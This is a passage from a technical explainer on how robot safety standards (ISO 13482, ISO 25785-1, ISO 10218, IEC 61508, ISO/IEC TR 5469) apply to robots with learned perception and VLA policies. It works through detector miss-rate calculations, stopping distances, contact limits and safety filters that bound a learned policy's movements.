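ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), the current edition, covers three types: mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and person carriers. It is an awkward fit for a robot that unloads linen for hospital staff. It also warns that no exhaustive, internationally recognized data on pain or injury limits for collisions existed when ISO published it.

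The second edition would fit better. The draft ISO circulated for voting, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), covers stationary, mobile and wearable robots in personal and professional service. It drops the clauses on person carriers and adds detailed requirements for wearable robots and new clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and robots that use elevators. It also applies to a robot with several intended uses if any of them falls within its scope, so a company selling one robot for both warehouses and hospital corridors would need to consider it. ISO registered the final text for formal approval in July 2025, and it was still at the approval stage in mid-2026.

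The move to the corridor also changes who has the duties. ISO 10218 divides them between the robot manufacturer and the integrator, but the draft of ISO 13482 places them on "the manufacturer and the supplier of the service robot". A company that assembles the parts and sells them as a service robot would probably count as its manufacturer. It could no longer rely on ISO 10218-1 to define the arm maker's duties to it. If the company intends the robot for a medical purpose, the robot may be a medical device, in which case ISO 13482 doesn't apply either.

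In a home, the robot may be near children and frail people who have had no training. ISO 13855, which engineers use to position safeguards such as scanners, relies on figures for how fast people approach. The draft of ISO 13482 cites that standard, but a footnote requires users to consider whether the figures suit elderly people and children. The scanner distance that was right for the warehouse may therefore be wrong for the same robot in a living room.

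### ISO 25785-1, for robots that must balance

Cutting the power is a common way to make a machine safe, but a robot that balances on two legs may then fall, possibly onto the person the stop was supposed to protect. IEEE (2025) noted in a report on humanoids that most existing robot standards assume the machine is fixed in place or stable when it stands still.

ISO 25785-1 is for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They can have legs, wheels or other means of moving. BSI, the British standards body, published the proposal for the standard as *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. The proposal explains why existing standards leave these robots out. ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, ISO 13482 doesn't cover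 industrial environments, and ISO 3691-4 excludes robots that balance actively.

The text was a committee draft in mid-2026. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, which would put publication in about mid-2028. The standard will cover only the robot. ISO plans a separate Part 2 on integration, and until it exists, a firm that deploys a two-legged humanoid in a warehouse will have no type C standard for integrating it.

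The example robot stands on its wheels without power, so ISO 25785-1 wouldn't apply to it. The standard would cover a wheeled humanoid such as R-noid only if the robot needs active control to keep its balance.

### Which standard applies to each of the six parties

| Party | International standard | US standard with specific duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | None | None |
| Arm maker | ISO 10218-1 | R15.06 Part 1 |
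| Base maker | ISO 3691-4, if the base counts as a driverless truck | R15.08 Part 1, if it sells a complete mobile robot |
| Scanner maker | IEC 61496 | – |
| Integrator | ISO 10218-2 | R15.06 Part 2, and R15.08 Parts 1 and 2 |
| Warehouse operator | None, unless it integrates the robot itself | R15.06 Part 3 and R15.08 Part 3 |

R15.06 is the American adoption of ISO 10218. According to The Robot Report, its first two parts are the ISO texts, and US and Canadian experts wrote a third on user requirements that the ISO standards don't cover. A3's *American National Standard for Industrial Mobile Robots* (2026), which is R15.08 Part 3, gives users guidance on managing changes to both the robot application and its workplace. Managers of the example warehouse should look out for changes such as higher pallet stacks or workers starting to crouch behind them.

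### No place for a company that supplies only the policy

Neither part of ISO 10218 has a clause heading on AI, machine learning or learned components. Jelizaveta Konstantinova, who sits on a robotics committee at Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, wrote in 2026 that Part 1 is based on predictable behaviour. She regards new AI standards, such as the draft ISO/IEC TS 22440 on AI in safety-critical systems, as an extension of Part 1. A policy that can respond to the same image with two different movements is hard to reconcile with a standard based on predictable behaviour.

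The draft of ISO 13482 comes closer. Its clause on "autonomous decisions and actions" covers design, safeguards, information for users and testing. But the clause applies to the decisions of the robot as a whole, and the duty stays with the robot's manufacturer and supplier.

Part 2 of ISO 10218 covers the policy indirectly. ISO's definition of a robot application includes the task program, which gives the robot its instructions for a particular job. In the example robot, the policy provides most of these instructions, so it presumably counts as part of the task program, which makes the integrator responsible for it. This is reasonable for an ordinary program, which the integrator has usually written and can always read, but the example integrator did not write the policy, can't read rules out of it, and gets a new one every month.

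There is a case for leaving the duty with the integrator. ISO dropped the idea of a collaborative robot because only a complete application can be safe beside people, and a policy, like a robot, is only part of an application. A certificate for the policy alone could give buyers false confidence. But an arm is incomplete too, and ISO still gives its maker a standard, a prescribed way to measure stopping distance and a list of topics for the handbook. The model vendor has no equivalent, and nothing in ISO 10218 requires it to tell the integrator how far the arm reaches under the latest version of the model or where the cameras were placed during training.

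Some proposals are starting to address the people who create learned components. ISO's *Humanoid robot datasets*, a committee draft in June 2026, would apply to organizations that create and manage data for training, validating and testing humanoids' models. It would cover the data's quality, security and privacy. However, the example robot is not a humanoid, and sound data doesn't guarantee a safe policy. China's planned ethics standard would set a management framework for the parties that develop, produce, operate, supervise and recycle humanoids. Depending on how the drafters define "develop", it might include a company that makes only the policy.

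For now, the integrator can't define the model vendor's safety obligations just by naming a standard in their contract. ISO 10218 has two parts, one for the robot and one for the finished application, so the parties could argue for years over what a clause requiring the policy to "comply with ISO 10218" meant for the policy alone. The integrator has to write out the information and tests it needs.

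## Deciding whether a learned component may carry a safety function

So far, the only learned component in the example robot has been the policy, and a laser scanner has protected the workers. The integrator may want a learned component to do some of the protecting. The scanner stops the arm for a parked pallet truck as well as for a worker, and it can't detect a worker crouching behind a pallet. A camera on a mast, feeding a network trained to recognize people, might do better in both cases. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype of this kind, which the German research institute is building with a sister institute in the hope of outperforming light barriers.

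Once the detector decides when the arm stops, it carries a safety function, and the integrator needs evidence that the function reaches SIL 2 or PL d. Engineers usually base this evidence on IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions that use electronics and software.

### The trace from requirement to code

IEC 61508 controls systematic faults by setting requirements for how people work. For the scanner stop, the maker of the safety controller writes down a requirement (cut power to the arm when the scanner reports a person), derives a design from it, writes the code and has someone else review it. The maker also links each piece of code to a requirement and each requirement to a test. After an accident, an engineer can follow these links to find the step where somebody made a mistake.

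IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft software part of the standard's next edition, states that nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures. It still allows a maker who has met all the requirements to claim the target failure rate for a safety function, based on a documented process instead of a measurement.

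A trained network has no trace from each requirement to the part that implements it. Its developers collect pictures, label the people in them and run an optimizer that adjusts a very large number of weights until the network's answers match the labels. Nobody can identify the weights that implement "detect a crouching worker", so a reviewer cannot check them against the requirement.

ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), offers guidance on this problem but sets no binding requirements. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to TR 5469, the training data replaces the specification, so the requirement exists only implicitly, across a collection of pictures.

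Fixing one weakness in a learned component can also make another worse. A programmer can often add a rule for one hazard and test it separately, but training a network on more pictures of crouching workers changes the same weights that detect walking ones. The network may then get better at detecting crouching workers and worse at detecting walking ones.

Ordinary measures of test coverage also lose most of their value. Testers of conventional software try to execute every branch of the code. A neural network performs much the same arithmetic on every image, so a few images can exercise all of its code and reveal almost nothing about how it treats others.

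According to a Fraunhofer IKS white paper on person detection, the machinery standards apply the same requirements to AI as to conventional software and give little guidance on which models to use, how to limit their errors or how to measure safety.

### Three classes of technology and six levels of use

TR 5469 sorts AI in two ways. One is by technology class, which depends on how far developers can show that the software has the properties needed for safety.

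| Class | Condition | Example on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| I | Developers can build and review it under existing functional safety standards | A short formula, fitted to measured stops, that predicts braking distance from speed and load |
| II | Existing standards cover only part of the task, but known extra methods can cover the rest | A fixed network that decides whether a person is in the picture |
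| III | Neither existing standards nor known extra methods are enough | The VLA policy |

An engineer can check the braking formula against physics, even though its coefficients came from data. Classifying the other two examples takes judgement, because TR 5469 says only that deep learning models are more likely to be class II or III. The detector seems to fit class II because each picture has a right answer. The policy accepts open-ended instructions, and several movements are often acceptable, so it is very hard to list the properties it should have.

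Each element of a product has its own class. The compiled library that does the detector's arithmetic can be class I while the network running on it is class II, so two suppliers to the same detector may have to meet quite different requirements for proof.

The usage level depends on what the AI does.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | A person detector that triggers the stop |
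| A2 | Works inside the safety system but can't make its decisions | A network that checks the scanner's signal for signs of a dirty window |
| B1 | Helps only in development, but the resulting function can decide automatically | A tool that writes code for the safety controller |
| B2 | Helps only in development, and the function makes no automatic decisions | A tool that helps develop a warning display for the shift leader |
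| C | Stands outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The policy, whose movements change how often the scanner has to stop the arm |
| D | Stands outside and can't affect it, thanks to separation and control of its behaviour | A label reader for stock records, on its own computer |

Class I software can follow existing standards at any level. For class II software at levels A1 to C, developers have to work out additional requirements for each use. TR 5469 offers no solution for class III software at those levels because no methods known at publication would reduce the risk enough. Software of any class may be used at level D, the only level at which it may keep learning while in use.

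The policy belongs at level C, where a class III component has no accepted route, because it can affect the safety function indirectly. In the opening case, a new policy reached beyond the distance that the scanner allowed for, which made a sound safety function inadequate. The integrator might miss this and assign the policy to level D because the scanner and brakes work without it.

To bring the policy down to level D, the integrator has to separate it from the safety function and restrict what it can do, for example with a space limit that the arm's own safety controller enforces. It then matters far less that the model vendor cannot prove much about the policy, which is the main argument for keeping a policy outside the safety function.

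### Evidence for a class II detector

For a network at class II, TR 5469 ties the test data to the hazard analysis through four checks. Applied to the crouching worker, they look like this:

1. The data must include every safety-relevant situation from the hazard analysis, such as crouching behind a pallet.
2. For each situation, the data must cover the reasonable variations, such as dark coats, bright vests and workers with only a helmet showing.
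3. The data must be large and diverse enough to cover the conditions in which the detector will work.
4. The answer must stay the same under changes that shouldn't matter, such as a slightly different camera angle.

The first check needs the integrator's hazard analysis and the other three need the detector maker's data, so neither firm can finish the checks alone. The maker may also regard its data as a trade secret. Even a well-designed dataset does not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour, so TR 5469 also calls for tests on data kept apart from the training set, possibly by a separate team or organization.

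### From the 2010 edition to the third

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, has an entry in its software tables on AI for "fault correction", meaning software that works out what has gone wrong and chooses a response. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, by the chip maker Analog Devices, this use of AI is not recommended above SIL 1, and is neither recommended nor discouraged at SIL 1. "Not recommended" is weaker than a ban, because a developer can still justify the technique to the assessor. A person detector doesn't correct faults, so the entry arguably doesn't apply to it, but Analog Devices reads the entry as guidance on AI in general. On that reading, a learned detector is not recommended for the example robot's SIL 2 stop.

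The third edition uses the classes from TR 5469. Under the IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1, on general requirements, the standard applies to class I software. It also applies to class II software, together with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification still in preparation. Class III appears only in a note that allows SILs for the hardware running such software, so the computer running the VLA could have a SIL but the VLA itself could not.

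The 2025 draft of Part 3, on software, is less clear. Its scope clause lists classes I, II and III together and refers to TR 5469 and TS 22440 for details. A model vendor could quote that clause as proof that IEC 61508 covers its policy. The integrator shouldn't accept this, because users must apply Part 3 together with Part 1, and Part 3's provisions on AI only refer to outside guidance. TR 5469 has no method for class III, so the references provide no method for a VLA. The wording may have changed since the draft, so the published text will need checking.

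The third edition had not come out by mid-November 2026. Voting on the final texts of Part 1 and Part 2, which covers hardware, closed on November 13, and the IEC's 2026 entry for Part 1 still listed it as in development. The IEC had registered the final text of Part 3 for approval on June 1. *Standards Development*, a page from the 61508 Association, an industry group that helps prepare the British contribution, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

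TS 22440 is further behind. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it, according to BSI.

- Part 1 contains the requirements. ISO/IEC registered it as a new project in May 2024, and the German standards body's entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, lists a German project on it that began in February 2025.
- Part 2 contains guidance. ISO/IEC registered it in May 2024 as well.
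- Part 3 contains examples of application. It reached the committee draft stage, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period on April 11, 2026.

If IEC 61508 comes out first, it will include class II before the additional requirements are final. Until then, a detector maker can prepare with TR 5469 but can't show full compliance.

### A detector that misses one person in a thousand

Suppose the integrator starts with conventional parts, slightly better than those in the earlier example. The scanner has a PFH of 8 × 10⁻⁸, the safety controller 1 × 10⁻⁸ and the brakes 5 × 10⁻⁸. The total is 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, or 1.4 dangerous failures per ten million hours, which is well below the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶.

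Then a learned detector replaces the scanner, and it misses one approach in a thousand. A detection rate of 99.9% would look excellent in a product brochure. With ten approaches an hour, the calculation is:

0.001 misses per approach × 10 approaches per hour = 0.01 misses per hour

The detector fails about once in 100 hours, which is 10,000 times the PL d limit. In 4,000 hours of work a year, a robot would miss a person about 40 times. Most of those people would be unharmed, because the arm would be elsewhere or they would step aside. But the integrator can't use this to excuse the misses, because the risk scoring that produced the SIL 2 target already accounted for people's chances of escape.

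To meet PL d with the same controller and brakes, the detector could contribute at most 9.4 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. This means it could miss no more than about one approach in 10.6 million.

A vendor could make the detector look adequate by rating it on the wrong scale. For rarely needed functions, the standard counts failures per demand, and one in a thousand falls within SIL 2. On that measure alone, the detector would qualify in a vault that somebody enters every other year. The hourly figure depends on both the miss rate, which the detector maker knows, and how often people approach, which the warehouse operator knows, so neither can state it alone. The draft of Part 1 therefore gives no final SIL to a part of a safety function.

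Comparing the detector with the scanner is a little unfair, because a scanner's PFH covers faults in the device, not people a fault-free scanner fails to detect. The scanner's maker addresses those misses through tests on specified objects under IEC 61496. A detector maker could likewise quote a PFH of 10⁻⁷ for its camera and computer, and that figure would be correct even if the network missed one person in ten. An integrator should ask for separate figures for faults and misses.

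Proving a very low miss rate takes a long time. If a detector gets through n independent approaches without a miss, its true miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in ten million therefore takes about 30 million approaches without a miss. The example robot would need 750 years, and a fleet of a thousand would need nine months. Throughout the test, some other device would have to protect the workers and record every approach. Testing would have to start again if the network were retrained.

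The result also holds only for conditions like those in the test. According to TR 5469, statistical evaluation in general relies on test data that resemble what the system will meet in use, and it can give a confidence interval for the error rate but no hard upper bound.

### What a second detector would have to do

The obvious remedy is a second detector, with either one able to stop the arm. The chance that both miss is

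P(both miss) = p × q

where p is the first detector's miss rate and q is the share of those missed approaches that the second also misses. With p at one in a thousand, PL d requires q to be no more than one in 10,000, even before the controller and brakes take their share of the limit.

| Detectors | q | Approaches missed by both | Misses per hour | Times over the PL d limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
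| One | – | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻² | 10,000 |
| Two, with 10% of misses in common | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻³ | 1,000 |
| Two, with 1% in common | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 100 |
| Two, fully independent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 10⁻⁵ | 10 |
| Two, as PL d requires | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 10⁻⁶ | At the limit |

Two equally good detectors fall short even if they are fully independent. To make up the shortfall, the second would have to do better on the people the first one misses than on people in general. In practice it is more likely to do worse on them, because poor light, an unusual posture or a dark coat against a dark floor makes a person hard for both to see. If the two networks learned from the same public pictures, they may also have the same gaps.

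Adding a third detector would meet the limit if all three missed independently, since together they would miss one approach in a billion. But if the other two also miss 1% of the approaches the first one misses, the result is again 100 times over the limit, and a fourth or fifth detector would not help with those cases. Checking more video frames doesn't help either, because 30 pictures a second of a worker hidden behind a pallet are not 30 independent chances to detect the worker.

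Diversity reduces the overlap. TR 5469 suggests measures such as using different development teams, labelling rules, training data and sensor types, and it says developers should back any claim of independence with testing and simulation. Two vendors may have adapted the same open model, so the integrator would have to ask. The hardware part of IEC 61508's third edition also adds requirements on common cause failures, where one cause disables several channels.

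The integrator will also face pressure to require both detectors to agree before the arm stops, because when either one can stop it, their false alarms add up and the robot stands still more often. Requiring agreement would cut the false alarms, but two independent detectors would then miss about one approach in 500. A similar problem arises if the learned detector is allowed to cancel the scanner's stop when it recognizes the obstacle as a pallet truck. The learned detector then carries the safety function at level A1, even if it is sold as an add-on.

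### Certified sensors and the argument over certification

At least one learned sensor, an AI camera that stops a machine when it detects a person in a critical zone, has a certificate. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (April 2025) reports that the sensor met SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of the standard, and calls it the first of its kind in the world.

The certificate is probably for SIL 1 because it predates the third edition of IEC 61508, and the 2010 edition's table advises against AI at every higher level. SIL 1 is one level below the example robot's requirement. IEC 61508 has rules for combining two sufficiently independent elements to reach the next level, but two copies of the same sensor would not count as independent.

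New kinds of sensor can reach SIL 2 without depending on a learned detector. Machine Design's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* reports that the certification body exida rated Sonair's sensor, which locates people by sound, at SIL 2 and PL d. Its dangerous failure rate is below one in a million operating hours. The sensor is new because it uses sound, so its certificate isn't a clear precedent for trained networks.

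Engineers disagree about whether anyone can soundly certify a learned detector. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on TR 5469, Peter Ladkin (2024) of the engineering firm Causalis calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learned subsystems for safety-critical use. The arithmetic above supports his scepticism at the higher levels. Even SIL 1 allows no more than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, so a detector that handles ten approaches an hour can miss at most one person in a million. Few makers are likely to have tested that many approaches.

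The case for certifying a learned person detector is that its performance can be tested. TR 5469 notes that IEC 61496 and another standard for protective sensors break detection down into measurable functions, such as a certain number of pixels returning a value within a tolerance. A laboratory can test these functions regardless of whether a programmer or an optimizer produced the software. The IEC is revising the second of these standards. The draft, listed in Slovenia's catalogue as *Varnost strojev* (2026) ("safety of machinery"), links sensor performance to SIL and PL.

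The safety argument is weakest where the network must recognize people in the camera's pixels. TR 5469 gives the example of trying to detect every pedestrian on a road, where it is hard to list all the forms a pedestrian can take, including a person in a wheelchair. A pixel test can show that the camera detects an object of a given size and contrast, but not that the network will recognize a worker bent double under a box as a person.

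A certificate for a learned detector is most credible when it lists the postures, clothing, distances and lighting it covers, along with the miss rate measured under those conditions. If a worker does something outside that list, the certificate is not evidence that the detector will work.

The integrator of the example robot can still benefit from a SIL 1 camera. If the scanner keeps its full distance and the camera can only add stops, the camera is at level C and may detect the crouching worker whom the scanner can't see. The integrator must not use the camera to justify shortening the scanner's distance, though the extra stops will give the warehouse operator a reason to ask for a shorter one.

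## Limiting the harm a learned policy can do

Integrators usually treat a policy that nobody can certify as untrusted. They assume that it may command any movement at any moment and put a conventional safety layer between it and the motors. In the example robot, this layer consists of the scanner, the safety controller, the brakes and the limits in the arm's own controller. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) concludes that VLAs on industrial robots must work behind certified mechanisms of this kind.

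This arrangement makes it much simpler to allocate safety assurance. The makers of the scanner, brakes and safety controller state how dependably their parts work, and the integrator claims that together these parts protect people whatever the policy does. The model vendor is responsible for performance, such as how fast the robot empties a pallet. A monthly model update doesn't invalidate the safety claim as long as the new version can't take the robot outside the limits the layer enforces.

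### The distance at which the robot must stop

The scanner has to detect a worker early enough for the robot to be at rest before the two meet. The integrator calculates the distance as

S = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + Dₛ + C

vₕ is the person's speed and vᵣ the robot's. Tᵣ is the reaction time, from when the person enters the scanner's field to when the robot starts braking, and Tₛ is the time it then takes to stop. The person keeps walking during both. The robot covers vᵣTᵣ before it brakes and Dₛ while braking. C is a margin for measurement errors and for an arm stretched out ahead of the body.

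For a person walking at 1.6 m/s and the robot moving at 1.0 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 s, a stopping time of 0.4 s, a stopping distance of 0.2 m and margins of 0.95 m:

S = 1.6 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.95 = 2.05 m

Suppose the integrator fits a heavier gripper, which raises the stopping time to 0.6 s and the stopping distance to 0.3 m:

S = 1.6 × 0.7 + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.95 = 2.47 m

The scanner's distance setting is now 42 cm too short. The integrator could either lengthen it or keep it and limit the robot to about 0.73 m/s. That speed assumes constant deceleration, so that stopping time is proportional to speed and stopping distance to speed squared.

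The distance is measured from the outermost point of the arm or its load. If the scanner sits on the base and the arm and box extend 0.9 m beyond it, the scanner has to cover 2.95 m. In the opening case, the update changed how far the arm and box extended.

| Input | Who can supply it |
|---|---|
| Person's speed | Standards give a figure, but the warehouse operator knows whether people run or ride scooters |
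| Reaction time | Scanner maker and safety controller maker, plus the integrator for the connection between them |
| Robot's speed | Integrator, which limits the arm and base together |
| Stopping time and distance | Arm maker and base maker, for a stated load |
| Load | Integrator for the gripper, warehouse operator for the boxes |
| Margins | Scanner maker for measuring errors, integrator for where the scanner sits |
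| Reach | Integrator if it enforces a limit on the arm's space, otherwise the model vendor |

No supplier can fill in the whole table. The integrator can avoid relying on the model vendor by enforcing the space limit, but it still needs the warehouse operator to report heavier boxes.

### Limits on contact

If the robot may touch people, the layer has to limit how hard it can hit them. A simple model treats the body as a spring that absorbs the energy of the impact:

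½μv² = F²/2k, so v = F/√(μk)

F is the highest acceptable force, k the stiffness of the body part and v the highest safe speed. The mass μ combines the body part's mass mₕ and the robot's moving mass mᵣ, with 1/μ = 1/mₕ + 1/mᵣ.

Suppose the force limit for a brief impact to the chest is 280 N, and the chest behaves like a 40 kg mass with a stiffness of 25,000 N/m. If the moving arm and its box together have a mass of 20 kg, the reduced mass μ is 13.3 kg and the robot may move at 0.49 m/s, about half its top speed. With a box 10 kg heavier, the permitted speed falls to 0.43 m/s. The model assumes a blunt surface. The corner of a box concentrates the force on a small area, so a robot carrying boxes would have to move even more slowly or keep its distance.

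### Handing control to a simpler controller

The simplest way to stop a robot is to cut the power at once, which makes spring-loaded brakes clamp the joints. The controller can instead brake the arm smoothly and then cut the power, or keep the power on and hold the arm still while a monitor checks that it doesn't move. These smoother stops are less likely to throw the load, but they need a working controller.

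Runtime assurance extends this idea beyond stopping the robot. The policy runs the robot while a monitor checks whether the robot is about to leave a safe region. If so, a switch gives control to a simple back-up controller that engineers have verified. The back-up might lower the box onto the nearest clear surface and fold the arm.

The monitor must act while the back-up can still succeed. If the base is rolling toward a rack at 1.0 m/s, and the switch takes 0.1 s and braking takes 0.2 m, then the handover must start at least 0.3 m from the rack. A monitor that checks every 0.05 s needs another 5 cm, because the robot moves that far between checks. Engineers have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the back-up, which can all be short conventional programs. A related technique, shielding, prevents particular actions, as Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) explain in *Robotics-Inspired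 Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a similar envelope built for Hitachi around a learned arm controller. In 10,000 simulated scenarios, the arm moved a workpiece while a person entered its space in different ways. Each protective measure improved safety, and using all of them together improved it more than any one alone.

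### Filters that correct each command

A full stop is a crude response to a carton in the arm's way. A safety filter changes the policy's command just enough to avoid the obstacle. Most recent designs use a control barrier function, h, which measures how much room the robot has left. It is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. At every control step, the filter finds the command u that solves

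minimize ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constraint limits how fast h can shrink, and the limit falls as h nears zero. If h is the distance to an obstacle and α is 10 per second, the gripper may approach at no more than 0.5 m/s from 5 cm away, and at no more than 0.1 m/s from 1 cm away. Movement that doesn't reduce the distance passes unchanged.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds such a filter, called AEGIS, to π₀.₅ without retraining it. A vision-language model names the object most likely to be in the way, a detector finds it in the image, and depth data give its position and size. The filter then keeps the gripper out of an egg-shaped volume around the object. Solving the filter's equation takes about a third of a millisecond.

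Later filters protect more than the gripper. The filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) also covers the wrist and forearm and tracks a moving obstacle. The one in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole arm and whatever it is holding, which matters for the example robot because its box hit the worker. When the *VLPSA* filter did not cover the held object, the share of episodes without a collision fell from 91.2% to 76.7%.

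All three filters work at every control step, so they don't have to wait for the policy's next chunk. But AEGIS and Agarwal's filter choose which obstacle to guard against when the task starts, and neither reacts to obstacles that appear later. The filter by Wilkinson and colleagues can react to them because it keeps updating its map of the whole scene.

### Collisions avoided and tasks lost

Hu and colleagues also built SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO benchmark with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path. Agarwal built the moving-obstacle version. The table shows results for π₀.₅ with and without each filter. The studies count collisions differently, so the rows can't be used to rank the filters.

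| Filter and obstacles | Episodes without a collision | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, still | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% | – |
| Agarwal, still | 16.6% → 73.0% | 60.0% → 60.3% | 15.1% → 51.7% |
| Agarwal, moving | 34.4% → 72.7% | 62.9% → 61.4% | 29.4% → 50.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, still | 23.1% → 91.2% | 49.1% → 55.5% | 18.3% → 52.1% |

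The filters prevent most collisions, and on average they reduce task success little or not at all. Hu and colleagues explain that an unfiltered arm often knocks over an obstacle, which then hides the object the arm was meant to pick up. But even with a filter, the robot completes the task safely only about half the time. With another whole-body filter, *WBAG* (2026), the scene stayed safe in 97.38% of episodes, and the robot completed the task safely in 59.38%.

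Success fell on some kinds of task, which the averages do not show. With AEGIS, success on long tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. With the filter by Wilkinson and colleagues, success on tasks that vary the target object fell from 49.5% to 39.0%, although the share completed without a collision rose from 20.8% to 38.2%. In Agarwal's tests with still obstacles, the robot avoided the obstacle but failed the task in 1.5% of episodes without a filter and in 21.9% with a filter guarding the gripper, wrist and forearm.

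A safety correction seems to disrupt a learned policy mainly by moving the arm somewhere the policy has no training for. Hu and colleagues saw arms lifted higher than in almost any training example, after which the policy behaved erratically. One remedy is to brake along the planned path, which keeps the arm in positions the policy was trained on but can't take it around an obstacle.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) instead changed the training, keeping the number of demonstrations fixed but having some reach the goal by curved or sideways-shifted paths. On a real arm with obstacles in its way, ordinary policies completed 0% of tasks safely, while policies with the new training and a filter completed up to 90%. Whoever trains the policy has to do this work, so the model vendor should base its performance claim on tests with the filter running.

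These figures don't justify replacing the example robot's scanner stop with a filter. They are percentages of short episodes with deliberately placed objects, and a collision in even 3% of them is far too many for a function that must meet SIL 2. Tests on real arms are also small. In Agarwal's test on a desktop arm, the arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it, but completed 11 placements with the filter and 13 without it.

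### Filters that depend on learned perception

The filter's mathematical guarantee of safety holds only if the robot starts in a safe position, follows its commands and has accurate information about the obstacle. Hu and colleagues attribute their remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, such as picking the wrong obstacle or underestimating its size. In 6 of Agarwal's 624 episodes with one kind of obstacle movement, the filter guarded a different object because of the same plausible but wrong name.

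A safety filter gives weaker protection when it shares the policy's perception. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) locates obstacles from the policy's attention, the internal weights that show which parts of an image influence its output. This saves computation, but if the policy overlooks a crouching worker, the filter may well overlook the same worker. The model vendor would also supply part of the safety layer, so one update could change both the policy and the filter.

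Buying the filter from another company doesn't fully solve this, for the same reason that two learned detectors can miss the same worker. Kim and colleagues call for ways to measure how independent two models are.

Wilkinson and colleagues rely less on recognition. Lidar and stereo cameras map occupied space, and the filter avoids everything on the map without having to identify it. A learned detector still removes the target object from the map so that the gripper can touch it. If the detector mistook a worker's hand for the target, the filter would allow contact with the hand.

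The arm's speed also limits what the filter can do. If a worker walks toward the arm at 1.6 m/s, an arm limited to 1.0 m/s can't back away fast enough, and the filter's equation may have no solution. Agarwal's program then executes the policy's original command and records the event. A product would need to stop the arm instead, starting at the separation distance calculated earlier. The scanner must therefore remain the means of protecting people, while the filter can reduce damage and unnecessary stops.

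### Dangers that depend on what the object is

A robot can obey every speed, force and distance limit and still hand someone a blade edge first, tip a hot drink into a lap, or give a medicine to the wrong patient. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* describes a 2018 case in which a warehouse robot in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site and 24 went to hospital. The robot was working as designed, but nobody had planned for what it was carrying.

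Some of these dangers become manageable when they are described in terms that a conventional device can check. The warehouse operator could exclude aerosols from the robot's operating conditions and have a barcode reader, separate from the policy, block those boxes. A hospital could keep the gripper closed until the code on the medicine matches the patient's wristband. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) applies the same approach to conductors that bridge both terminals of a battery. Its filter uses the geometry of the work area to check for a bridge and leaves the policy unchanged.

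Kim and colleagues propose two gates. A decision gate reviews each plan and can reject it or ask the user to clarify, while an action gate limits the movement itself. In their example, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child approaches. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot stop while still holding the pan. Instead, a monitor responds to the danger by setting a keep-out zone of 1.0 m, rather than the 0.3 m that would be enough to prevent collisions alone. The decision gate lets the robot continue if the action gate can maintain that distance, and the robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther away.

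Recognizing the pan and the child is the difficult part, and it takes a learned model. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested learned filters that take the safety rule as a written instruction. The filters reduced collisions, but those given exact obstacle positions preserved the task and enforced the rules more reliably than those working from camera images, which still had high collision rates on two tasks. Until such filters improve, it is usually safer to keep dangerous objects out of the robot's operating conditions, and only the warehouse operator can enforce that day to day.

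### When stopping is dangerous

The safety layer relies on a stopped robot being harmless. This is roughly true of the example robot, unless it stops while holding a heavy box over a walkway. It is false for the balancing robots that the draft ISO 25785-1 covers. A two-legged one can weigh up to 150 pounds (68 kg), according to EHS Today.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that engineers define approved exits for when a robot loses permission to continue, then withdraw permission at random points and compare its behavior with the plan. For the example robot, the integrator could write one exit for an empty gripper, another for a box above the shelf and a third for a box over the walkway.

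A balancing robot might crouch or sit down before its power goes off. This makes the safety claim harder to support, because the motors, battery and balance software must all keep working during the stop, so their failure rates count toward the PFH of the safety function. If the balance software is learned, the robot's manufacturer faces the same difficulty as the maker of a learned person detector.

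### Stops that nobody needed

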